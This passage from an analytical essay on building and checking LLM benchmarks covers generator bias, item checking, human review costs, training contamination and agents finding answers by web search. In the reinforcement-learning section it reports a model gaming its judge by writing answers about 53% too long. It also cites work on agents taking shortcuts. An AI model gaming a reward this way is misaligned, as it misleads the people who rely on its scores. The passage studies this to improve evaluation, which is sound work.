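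AutoSciBench shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 4.8 by 15.2 points on average on Opus 4.8's tasks, while Opus 4.8 wins by 3.4 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. This is probably because each generator kept revising its tasks until it failed them, so the tasks target its own weaknesses. Generator bias can therefore help or hurt the generator, depending on how the test maker selects the questions.

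The obvious remedy is to use several generators, as YourBench does and as Majurski and Matuszek do. If five models each write a fifth of the questions, and each has a ten-point advantage on the questions it wrote, the advantage shrinks to two points overall and cancels out when those five are compared with each other. A sixth model from another company would still be at a two-point disadvantage, so the generators should ideally include every model family in the comparison.

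How2Bench and StepBench don't have this protection. GPT-4.1 edited all of their reference procedures, GPT-5 was the teacher model for both of their small judges, and an OpenAI model has the highest score for written procedures in each. OpenAI's models may well deserve their lead, but neither paper checks this by repeating the editing with another company's model, which would be fairly easy.

### The cake-flour page again

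YourBench would recover some of what the step-based pipelines lose from wikiHow's cake-flour page. Its question writers would receive the reader questions as well as the steps, so their questions could cover sifting five times, how the two methods differ, or any warnings and ingredient amounts.

The other generators would make less use of the page. AutoBencher would treat flour substitutes as one topic among many and drop it as soon as the models did well on it. BenchMaker would need only a request for questions about baking substitutes, not the page itself. AutoSciBench's method would keep complicating the task, perhaps by adding a pantry list with a mislabelled jar, until its own solver failed. The resulting task would test careful reading more than baking.

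All of these questions are easier to mark than a written recipe, but they measure something different. Llama 3.1 8B left the cornstarch out of its recipe, and a question about how much cornstarch to add would have revealed that the recipe needed it.

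## Checking items before release, and what checking costs

A generated item can be faulty in several ways, and a check that catches one can miss the rest. In the cake-flour example, the reference is wrong if two tablespoons of cornstarch isn't the right amount. The task is unclear if the title doesn't specify which flour the cook starts with. A multiple-choice question has two right answers if a distractor also makes cake flour. The scorer may fail answers that people would accept. A model may also score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

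The table lists what the makers of How2Bench and StepBench did about each of these.

| Question | How2Bench | StepBench |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reference right? | GPT-4.1 checked all 7,000 | People compared 200 edited procedures with the wikiHow originals |
| Is the task clear? | GPT-4.1 filtered out unclear tasks | People repeated the filter's decision on 200 candidates |
| Is there one right answer? | GPT-4.1 judged whether the steps were nearly the only way | No reported check of distractors or alternative orders |
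| Does the scorer agree with people? | Three people labelled 200 answers | Three people labelled 200 answers |
| Does the score measure the ability? | Training experiments | Correlations between tasks |

The fourth row fares best, since both small judges agreed with people on a little over 80% of answers. But in those studies the people and the judges used the same references, so high agreement doesn't show that the references are right.

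### GPT-4.1 checks its own references

Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each How2Bench reference reasonably achieves its goal, and it accepted 96.6% of them. But GPT-4.1 had also produced these references, and all 7,000 had presumably passed a nearly identical check at the end of the pipeline. The roughly 240 rejections may mostly reflect how much GPT-4.1's answers vary with the wording of the question.

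One of the printed How2Mine records shows what this kind of check can miss. Its goal is to install a waterproofing system in an underground space. The steps are to specify a waterproofing product, make sure the membrane bonds to the structure, specify a system for the floors and walls, confirm that the installers are trained, and have the manufacturer review the soil report. None of the steps involves installing anything, and the soil report is reviewed only after the product is chosen. The list is a reasonable checklist for an architect but a poor reference for that goal. A model that gave real installation steps could lose the point, because the judge's prompt describes the reference as guaranteed to work.

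This bad record passed every stage, and it is the paper's only full example for industrial work, the topic on which Qwen3 8B scored lowest. Faulty references may account for some of that low score, though one bad record isn't evidence of a high error rate.

### People check 200 StepBench procedures

Rahmani and colleagues had three people look at each of 200 StepBench procedures, with the original wikiHow steps beside GPT-4.1's edited version. A majority judged the editing correct for 81.5% of them, or 163 out of 200. The usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of this size is:

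1.96 × √(0.815 × 0.185 / 200) ≈ 0.054

The true share is therefore probably between 76.1% and 86.9%. That means roughly 900 to 1,650 of the 6,885 procedures are faulty, with a best guess of about 1,270.

Comparing this with the 96.6% doesn't show that How2Bench has better references, because the two checks measured different things. The StepBench annotators judged whether the editing had kept every necessary step, removed the unnecessary ones and left a logical order. They weren't asked whether the instructions work. If a wikiHow page gave the wrong amount of cornstarch and GPT-4.1 left it alone, the procedure would pass, while an edit that left in a harmless tip would fail. The rate of label errors could therefore be higher or lower than 18.5%.

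Many of the faults seem to do little damage when models write whole procedures. The judge failed only 7.9% of GPT-5.6-sol's answers on that task. Even if all those failures were on procedures with faulty references, the model still passed more than half of the faulty ones (10.6% of all procedures). The faults matter more for ordering questions. A leftover tip that could go anywhere in the list hardly affects the judge's verdict on a written answer, but it makes matching the exact order partly a matter of luck.

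The annotators' agreement with one another ranged from 84.5% to 89.5%, so three different annotators would probably have rejected a somewhat different set of items. The 5.4-point margin doesn't include this uncertainty.

Rahmani and colleagues then reused the same procedures to test their judge, so people had already found fault with about 37 of the 200 references in that study. Comparing the judge's mistakes on those 37 with its mistakes on the other 163 would be an easy way to find out how much faulty references affect the judge.

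In the earlier filter, GPT-4.1 decides whether a wikiHow method is a proper task. The human majority vote agreed with it on 82.0% of another 200 candidates, deliberately chosen to include both accepted and rejected methods. The 82.0% doesn't distinguish between bad methods that the filter accepted and good methods that it rejected, and only the wrongly accepted ones put bad items in the benchmark.

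### Panels of models

Using a different model to check items is far cheaper than hiring people. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) does this for exam questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts a question and answer from notes on Wikipedia articles, and OpenAI's o3 checks the draft for ambiguity, factual errors and missing assumptions. Sonnet then adds three distractors, which o3 checks separately. o3 flagged about three in five drafts and just under half of the sets of distractors.

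Claude gets one attempt to repair each flagged draft. About three quarters of these drafts passed o3's second check. The rest, around 15% of all items, stay in the pool with a warning flag.

Schmidt argues that a model has the same blind spots when checking its drafts as when writing them, and reports that self-checking flagged far fewer drafts in early trials. The argument is plausible, but the flag rates alone don't establish it, because an overly strict checker also flags more. Many of o3's flags may have been false alarms or minor complaints. The multiple-choice test uses the hardest 100 questions from a pool of 200. I would expect faulty questions to be concentrated among these, yet four models got 98 of them right.

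That suggests few answer keys are wrong. But all four models tested come from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models checked and wrote the questions, so they may make some of the same mistakes as the models that did that work.

For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to make 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers. Gemini 3 Flash writes each question and checks its own work. An advisory model then assesses the question on six criteria, including scientific consistency and the plausibility of the distractors, and forces revisions. Qwen3.5-plus, the best model on exact matches, still missed 16.8% of the questions. Some of those are surely hard, and others may have a wrong answer key, but the score doesn't show which are which.

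Other test makers have several models vote on each question. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions for the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow. Software first rejected 4,433 middle-school questions and 1,770 high-school questions because they were near-duplicates, inappropriate or at the wrong reading level, and Claude wrote replacements. Three models from different companies then judged whether each answer was accurate and whether the question fitted its standard. A question was kept only if all three approved it.

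Only 45 middle-school and 44 high-school questions were removed because of disagreement, leaving 1,078 and 1,150 in the final tests. All three models had approved every remaining question as fitting the standards, but a former science teacher who then reviewed questions for fit found it imperfect.

A panel of model judges can unanimously approve many faulty items if the judges share the same misconceptions. Suppose 100 items are faulty and each of three judges misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given item is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so about one faulty item passes. But if ten of the 100 contain a popular misconception that all three models learned from similar text, all ten pass, and adding more such models to the panel would not catch them.

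Requiring unanimity also removes good items. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, the panel discards about 14%. The discarded items are likely to be the harder ones, which are often the most useful for comparing strong models.

In the science study, one panel member, gpt-oss-120b, was later among the nine models that took the test, and another, Nemotron 3 Super, graded all the answers. If either model is wrong about something in school science, that error could affect both the choice of questions and the scores.

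### BenchMarker's tests for multiple-choice questions

A more specific checklist may help, because a judge can apply a narrow rule more consistently than a general request to find faults. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, borrowed theirs from research on school and university exams. Their tool runs three tests on each multiple-choice question:

- **Contamination.** The tool searches Google for the question and its answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item itself appears on any of the pages. A page that merely contains the relevant fact doesn't count.
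- **Shortcuts.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the options. They choose an answer and guess what the question was. The tool flags the item if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question.
- **Writing errors.** Judge models apply 19 rules, such as having one right answer, using plausible distractors and stating the question clearly. Each rule has its own prompt with a definition and six examples.

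The shortcut test improves on simply hiding the question, as Chizhov and colleagues did with HellaSwag, because it separates shortcuts from cases where a model works out what the question was. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it's the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models got 83% of the questions right from the options alone, but the tool counted only 6% as having shortcuts.

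Balepur and colleagues compared the tool's judges with 8,042 human labels. For each test on research benchmarks, the table gives the single judge with the highest Cohen's kappa. Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Test | Human labels | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 229 | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 271 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors | 3,419 | 82% | 0.53 |

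These are moderate results. For writing errors, a judge that never flagged anything would score 74%, because most labels are "no flaw". The published scores imply that the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught about two thirds of the real flaws and that about a third of its flags were false alarms.

It did worse on another 4,123 labels for exam questions that people had written for students. Flaws were much rarer in those questions, so never flagging anything would have been 93% accurate, but its accuracy was only 86%. By my calculation from the published scores, roughly seven in ten of its flags were false alarms.

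An item can break a writing rule and still have a correct label. According to the tool, every HellaSwag item breaks at least two of the rules, but the rules are meant for exam questions and fit HellaSwag badly because the task in HellaSwag is to choose the continuation of a passage.

Writing flaws seem to affect benchmark results. When Balepur and colleagues removed all questions with two or more writing errors from 12 benchmarks, some of the ten tested models moved by up to two places, a bigger change than removing random questions produced. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. That may be a fair correction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall at detecting writing errors, so it was probably used to choose which questions to remove. If it flagged questions that it found confusing, removing them would have improved its results.

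The tool can also check repairs. GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, has fewer questions with several right answers (4%, compared with 18% in HellaSwag) but more with grammatical mismatches between question and options (79%, compared with 68%). MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding distractors that a language model wrote, and the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One such question asks for the change in an element's atomic number. The original right answer is "zero", and a new distractor is "does not change".

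Asking a model to fix the flaws doesn't reliably work. GPT-5.2 rewrote TruthfulQA questions using a list of their writing errors. The share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new error. A repair loop therefore needs to repeat every test after each repair, including those the item had already passed.

### The price of human checks

The human study of How2Score cost $18 per example, about 1,100 times as much as the 1.6 cents that How2Mine spent on each procedure. At that rate, people could check:

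| Items | Cost at $18 each |
|---|---|
| 200 | $3,600 |
| All 7,000 in How2Bench | $126,000 |
| All 351,162 that How2Mine produced | $6.3 million |

Checking How2Bench alone would cost 22 times as much as the whole pipeline that produced it.

This is only an indication of what checking references would cost, because the annotators labelled model outputs. Each example had three annotators, paid an average of $28 an hour, so the cost implies about 13 minutes per person per example. Checking one reference might take less time, since the annotators had to read two procedures and list every critical failure. But Chang and colleagues had screened out topics that need specialised knowledge. Someone who can tell whether a lathe procedure or a property sale is right will usually charge more than $28 an hour and may need to look things up.

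Checking takes time as well as money. Reading each of the 7,000 items three times, at 13 minutes per reading, would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A large team could finish in weeks, but the test maker would have to find and train it first.

### How many items to sample

Checking a random sample is much cheaper, and it gives a good estimate of the error rate. If about 10% of items are faulty, the 95% margins are:

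| Items checked | Margin | Cost at $18 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | $1,800 |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | $3,600 |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | $7,200 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | $18,000 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many items. The size of the benchmark hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 200 items is about as informative for a pool of 351,000 as for a benchmark of 7,000.

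If a sample contains no faults, the upper 95% limit on the fault rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. A test maker who wants to show that fewer than 1% of items are faulty therefore needs to check about 300 and find no faults. Those checks would cost $5,400, nearly as much as running How2Mine on 980,000 pages.

But checking a sample gives an estimate of how many items are bad without finding most of them. The StepBench annotators identified 37 faulty procedures. If the 6,685 procedures that nobody checked are faulty at the same rate, they include more than 1,200 others, so deleting the 37 would hardly change the benchmark's error rate.

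A model can help choose which items people check. Suppose 700 of 7,000 items are faulty, and a model judge catches two thirds of them while wrongly flagging 13% of the good items, roughly as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with writing errors. It would flag about 1,280 items. People could check those for about $23,000 and remove some 470 faulty ones, leaving about 230 and lowering the error rate from 10% to around 3.5%. People should also check a random sample of the unflagged items to estimate how many faulty ones the judge missed.

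Test results can also point to suspicious items. Schroeder and colleagues recommend checking each item's discrimination. If weak models get an item right more often than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong, and the item is a good one for a person to review first. This method can't catch a mistake that the strong models share with the answer key.

### Whether the score measures the named ability

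A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if every item is correct. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found that many had vague or disputed definitions of what they measure, and tasks that didn't represent it well. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

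The review ends with eight recommendations. Test makers should define the ability they want to measure, avoid measuring other things along with it, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the score supports the claims they base on it.

Sampling error is a fairly small concern for How2Bench and StepBench, because with about 7,000 items it shifts a model's score by at most 1.2 points either way. The definitions matter more. StepBench's subtitle describes it as diagnosing "real-world procedural understanding in AI agents", but the models only answer questions about short texts. They don't use tools, notice that something has gone wrong or recover from it.

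Some of StepBench's more detailed conclusions are also doubtful. Command A and Qwen3 14B write valid procedures about equally often, but Command A is far better at finding a missing step. Rahmani and colleagues take this to mean that Command A is better at recovering missing content, but the ambiguous term "step index" in the prompt could explain the gap just as well. Rewording the prompt and rerunning the test would take very little effort.

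Chang and colleagues tested more directly whether How2Bench measures something besides format. They trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for passing How2Judge and for having the right format and length. The model's score rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. They reasoned that if the model was mainly learning the format, training on one topic should help about equally on all the others.

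Training only on science procedures raised the overall score to 47.9%, nearly as much as training on all 14 topics. The law score rose by 14.9 points, compared with 15.6 when training on all topics. By the paper's reasoning, this fits the format explanation fairly well. Training only on food procedures gave about half of the full gain, which fits less well. The model may also have learned something generally useful, such as leaving out fewer steps.

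Another experiment provides better evidence against the format explanation. Chang's team applied the same reinforcement learning to early and late versions of Olmo 3 7B. A version from a tenth of the way through pretraining gained 3.6 points, and the final version gained 20.3. If the training had only taught the format, the gains should have been more even across versions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave the trained models higher scores, so the gains aren't limited to How2Judge, although all three judges could share a preference that people don't have.

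Human readers could test that last possibility by judging 200 answers from before the training and 200 from after it, without knowing which were which. At $18 an answer, this would cost about $7,200.

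## Test material that models have already read

A model that has met the cake-flour recipe before can pass the item from memory. It can meet the recipe, or something close to it, in four ways:

| Route | Cake-flour example | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source page in training | The training data include wikiHow's cake-flour page | It may remember the cornstarch, though not in the item's wording |
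| Reading the finished item in training | The training data include StepBench's published files | It may remember the recorded answer itself |
| Practising similar tasks in training | The model writes thousands of other procedures, and a judge model scores them | It learns what a passing answer looks like, but nothing about flour |
| Searching during the test | The model looks up the recipe while answering | It can copy the steps |

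Practice isn't contamination, because the model never sees the test's own material. But it can raise scores a lot, and in experiments by Chang and colleagues, it raised them more than reading the source pages did.

Finished items can also reach a model in altered form. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper about AI agents that take shortcuts, cites earlier work showing that paraphrased items can get past a check for matching text and that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without containing an exact copy.

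### Reading the source page up to ten times

How2Bench's source pages come from the DCLM crawl, so many of them are probably in the training data of any model trained on DCLM. Other large crawls cover much of the same web, so most other models were probably trained on some of these pages too. GPT-4.1 rewrote the goals and steps, so the finished items were new, but they are now public and later models may have been trained on them.

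To find out how much training on the source pages helps a model, Chang and colleagues took Olmo 3 7B and 32B at the end of pretraining and trained each on another 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some web pages appeared in this text one, three, six or ten times, and others didn't appear at all. They then ran their pipeline on the pages and tested the models on 13,500 of the resulting procedures, 2,700 from each of the five groups of pages.

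They also measured how well the models knew the pages, using perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens on the page, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means it predicted every token with certainty.

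| Times the page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, score | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B, score | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

After ten readings, the 7B and 32B models had nearly memorized the pages, but their scores rose by at most 3.3 and 6.1 points. Almost all of that gain came with the first reading. Any change from later readings was too small to distinguish from chance, which alone could move the gap between two groups by about 2 points for the 7B model and 2.5 for the 32B.

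It isn't obvious why the gain stops there. A model may have memorized a page's wording but fail to recall it when given a goal that GPT-4.1 has rewritten. The judge also gives no extra credit for matching the page's wording.

This is good evidence that How2Bench doesn't mainly measure how well a model recites web pages, at least for models of this size. If it did, a model that could almost recite the pages would score far above 16.5%.

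The effect isn't negligible, though. The paper's introduction mentions only the 7B model's three-point gain, but the 32B model gained 6.1 points, more than the 3.7 that separate GPT-5 from Claude 4.5 Opus on How2Bench. Larger models generally memorise more, so having read more of the source pages could plausibly determine which of two closely matched leading models scores higher.

The experiment also doesn't test the effect of reading finished benchmark items. The models read web pages, not How2Bench records, so they never saw the exact goal and materials list in the test prompt. A model that had read the records would have a much better cue for recalling the steps. Repeating the experiment with records in place of pages would measure this effect.

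The result also doesn't carry over to questions with fixed answers. Remembering that the page puts the butter before the jam hardly helps a model write a good sandwich recipe, but it lets the model answer a question about the order of the steps that it couldn't answer by reasoning.

### StepBench procedures from 2026

Rahmani and colleagues instead used pages that most of the models they tested couldn't have been trained on. They made 214 procedures from 94 wikiHow articles created in 2026, after 11 of the 12 models were released. They couldn't establish whether the twelfth, GPT-5.6-sol, came out before or after these articles.

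This set, StepBench-Val, covers 27 of the 81 categories. To make the comparison fairer, Rahmani and colleagues used only those categories from the main benchmark and reweighted its scores to match the lengths of the new procedures. The table shows the change in score from the old procedures to the new ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Whole procedure | Exact order | Next step | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step |
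|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | −15.7 | −11.7 | −8.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, temperature 0 | −13.8 | −20.7 | −8.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | −21.7 | −7.2 | −7.9 | −8.8 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −22.1 | −0.1 | −6.1 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −2.0 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Average of all 14 configurations | −16.2 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

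All 14 configurations did worse on ordering, next steps and whole procedures. Scores fell by 16.2 points on whole procedures, the task closest to what people ask chatbots to do. Three of the tasks barely changed, and the rankings held up fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. The paper's abstract leaves out the 16.2-point fall. It reports that "comprehension scores and rankings remain stable" and takes this to suggest that memorisation has little influence, which is a generous summary of these results.

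Rahmani and colleagues are much more careful in the appendix, where they treat the comparison as a check on how the results change between two datasets, not as a test that can rule contamination in or out.

Even the three stable tasks are weaker evidence than they look. With 214 procedures, the 95% margin of error for one model scoring around 60% is about 6.6 points. Averaging over 14 configurations reduces that error less than it would if they hadn't all answered the same questions. A real drop of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

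The 16-point fall is too large to be noise, but memorised source pages probably don't explain most of it. In the Olmo experiment, reading the pages added only three to six points. Llama 3.1 8B's score also fell further than GPT-5.6-sol's, although a larger model should have memorised more of the old articles.

The new procedures may simply be harder. wikiHow already had so many articles before 2026 that the latest ones may cover newer or more obscure tasks. Their goals are also shorter, averaging 7.1 words compared with 10.6, and a short goal gives a model less information about which method the reference uses. But when Rahmani and colleagues matched the two sets by goal length instead of procedure length, the average fall grew to 19.7 points. This is only weak evidence against short goals as the cause, because the older set had just 73 goals of six words or fewer.

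Memorisation looks most plausible on the ordering task. Scores fell most for the models that were best at it and hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Strong models may have remembered the original order of the steps in the old articles. However, if more of the new procedures have several valid orders, this would also lower strong models' scores most, since weak models were already getting those questions wrong.

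Using new articles also can't remove a model's general familiarity with wikiHow. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) provides evidence of similar familiarity in models that forecast time series, such as sales or temperatures, even on data from after their training. Text differs from time series, but a 2026 article on a baking substitute may well repeat what dozens of older pages recommend.

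A better test might use the older articles. Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023, but the StepBench crawl dates from 2025, so it probably includes articles that later models could have read but Llama couldn't. If the later models' lead over Llama were larger on those articles than on articles from before 2024, that would point to memorisation. Differences in difficulty between the two groups of articles would affect all the models, so they would distort this comparison much less.

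### Training with the judge as the reward

Chang and colleagues trained three small models, including Qwen3 8B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The models wrote eight procedures for each goal. Each procedure could earn one point for passing How2Judge, one for having a correctly numbered list with the right number of steps, and up to one for its length.

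The training procedures came from the same pool as the test. But software had removed any candidate test item that closely resembled a training procedure, so the models were trained on the task but not on the test answers. The table gives their scores before and after training, their gains under two other judges, and their average change on 12 unrelated benchmarks.

| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Other benchmarks |
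|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% → 43.5% (+13.2) | +9.2 | +9.2 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% → 48.6% (+10.1) | +8.8 | +8.0 | +0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3% → 37.9% (+10.6) | +11.1 | +6.8 | +1.05 |

The length reward turned out to be essential. An answer got the full point if its length was within 20% of the reference's. Otherwise it got:

length reward = e^(−5(d − 0.2) / 0.8)

where d is the difference in length as a fraction of the reference. An answer 53% longer than the reference, for example, gets only 0.13.

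In an early run without this reward, Qwen3 8B learned to write answers that were 53% too long on average, and its score rose to 67.0%, close to GPT-5's 68.0%. The 4B model reached 54.4% with answers 34% too long. A short training run is unlikely to have made an 8B model as good as GPT-5 at giving instructions, and Chang and colleagues treat these gains as length gaming.

With the length reward, both Qwen models' answers stayed very close in length to the references. A little of the 4B model's gain may still come from length, because its answers seem to have been about 8% shorter than the references before training. At the rate Chang and colleagues estimated for How2Judge, that would account for about three of the 13 points it gained.

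Most of the improvement also appears under the other judges. Gemini's verdicts are better evidence than GPT-5's, which are less independent because How2Judge was trained on them. The gains under Gemini were 64% to 80% as large as under How2Judge. The difference may come from the models learning to fit How2Judge's particular scoring, although a stricter judge may also give smaller gains.

The models don't seem to have improved by absorbing facts from how-to pages. Chang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models to copy the reference procedures, and scores fell by 1.2 to 8.2 points. If absorbing facts had caused the improvement, this training should have helped too. It also made the models' answers shorter, which probably explains some of the fall.

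The 12 other benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, logic and chat. Individual score changes ranged from −2.8 to +5.4 points, but the averages hardly moved, so the training did no obvious harm. None of the 12 tests how-to knowledge, so they can't show whether the improvement carries over to how-to questions in a different format. Scoring the trained models on StepBench's whole procedures would be a good test of this, because its prompt doesn't give a materials list or the number of steps.

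### When practice counts as progress

Training on a test's task affects far more than how-to benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instructions and test-like questions to pretraining. For the same computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school math.

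They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which was no longer statistically significant. The same kind of training could also create the lead artificially. Older models that received it scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, and the gap vanished again once both groups had received it.

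HellaSwag, which includes questions drawn from wikiHow, helped researchers distinguish practice at a type of test from memorisation of its questions. The standard scoring method compares how probable a model finds each ending, and newer models had no clear lead when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the four endings listed as options, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. They were probably just better at multiple-choice tests, since memorising the questions can't easily explain a lead that appears in only one format.

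Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this kind of practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. They recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B with extra training for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. This lead almost disappeared after every version had practised on the test questions, with a single worked answer to start from. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, kept its advantage.

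By this standard, the trained Qwen3 8B writes better How2Bench procedures, and may well write better instructions in general. Both Gemini and How2Judge rated it as leaving out fewer necessary steps, and that would help a person following its instructions however the model learned to do it.

However, the training makes comparisons with other models unfair. The trained 8B model scores 48.6%, above Qwen3 32B's 46.0%, but the 32B model hasn't had the same training and might gain just as much from it. The same problem arises whenever one company trains on how-to procedures with a judge and another doesn't, and outsiders usually can't tell which companies have.

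The pool behind How2Bench contains about 344,000 procedures that aren't in the test, which is plenty for giving open models equal practice. Wang and Heckel's method wouldn't transfer as easily, because it rewards a model for giving its most common answer, and two written procedures are almost never identical.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct check is to compare the test with the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning. But only someone who has the training data can do this, and most companies don't publish theirs.

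Matching exact text would also miss many How2Bench source pages, because GPT-4.1 reworded the items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists paraphrasing as a weakness of both text matching and Min-K% Prob, which needs only the model's probabilities. Min-K% Prob looks at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities aren't very low, the model may have seen the text before. *LastingBench* (2025) describes another method, PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence on the original items with its confidence on similar rewritten ones.

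Signals from a single item are weak, so newer methods combine many items. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect items with similar items that the model definitely hasn't read. If the model finds the suspect items systematically more familiar, it has probably trained on them.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** does the same when no unread items exist. Another model writes artificial ones for the comparison.
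- **CoDeC** shows the model one item from a dataset before testing its confidence on another. An example usually helps if the dataset is new. If the example often lowers the model's confidence, the model may already know the dataset.

Across 25 models, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Tossing a coin would get about half.

In the most controlled comparison, where the researchers knew exactly what four models had read, CoDeC flagged every dataset as already read, including the parts that the models hadn't read. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12 of 32 cases, because its artificial text was too easy to tell from real text. It got 23 right when it had much more data for writing that text.

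LLM Dataset Inference did best in this comparison, with 28 of 32 correct. But all four errors were failures to detect training on ordinary web pages, the kind of text most like How2Bench's sources. In a more realistic comparison, it wrongly flagged three Olmo 2 models as trained on material from MMLU and DROP, a reading test, apparently because it treated a difference between two parts of a benchmark as a sign of training.

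The same mistake would be likely with StepBench. StepBench-Val is the obvious set of unread items to compare with the older procedures, but its goals are shorter and its tasks may be harder. It is also far too small, since Zarzecki and colleagues used well over 1,000 texts for each side of the comparison. They didn't test any benchmarks with free-form answers, so there is no reason to expect these methods to settle whether a model has read How2Bench.

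### Finding the answer during the test

A model with web access can find test material during the test, even if it hasn't memorised any. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that search the web before answering medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source but no answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

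Their main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found pages with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, its current answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% of the time just after. Part of this jump occurred because the agent was marked wrong if it hadn't yet given an answer.

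The effect on overall scores is smaller. The abstract reports an effect of up to 4%, a figure that seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches hadn't turned up any benchmark-related sites. But it found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added two points at most. The rest of the gap may just be due to differences in difficulty between the questions.

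Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. On a harder test, similar leaks could raise the score a lot.

The case most relevant to how-to benchmarks is Valyu, an agent that searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues found no leaks on the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, they report leaks for 65 of 100 questions in their appendix and 78% in the main text. Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent leaks if the test questions come from those sources.

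An agent that finds the source page for a how-to item has found the answer, whereas one that finds the source article for a medical exam question may still have some reasoning to do. An agent that searches for "how to make cake flour from all-purpose flour" may well find the wikiHow page that the reference answer came from, and then it only has to copy four steps.

Blocking wikiHow would prevent that, but many other baking sites give the same substitution. Blocking it would also make the test less realistic, because a good assistant should look up recipes. A how-to test with web access can still be useful if its makers publish which pages each agent visited and treat the score as a measure of finding and following good instructions, not of knowing them.

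## How fast benchmarks are used up, and how late their errors are found

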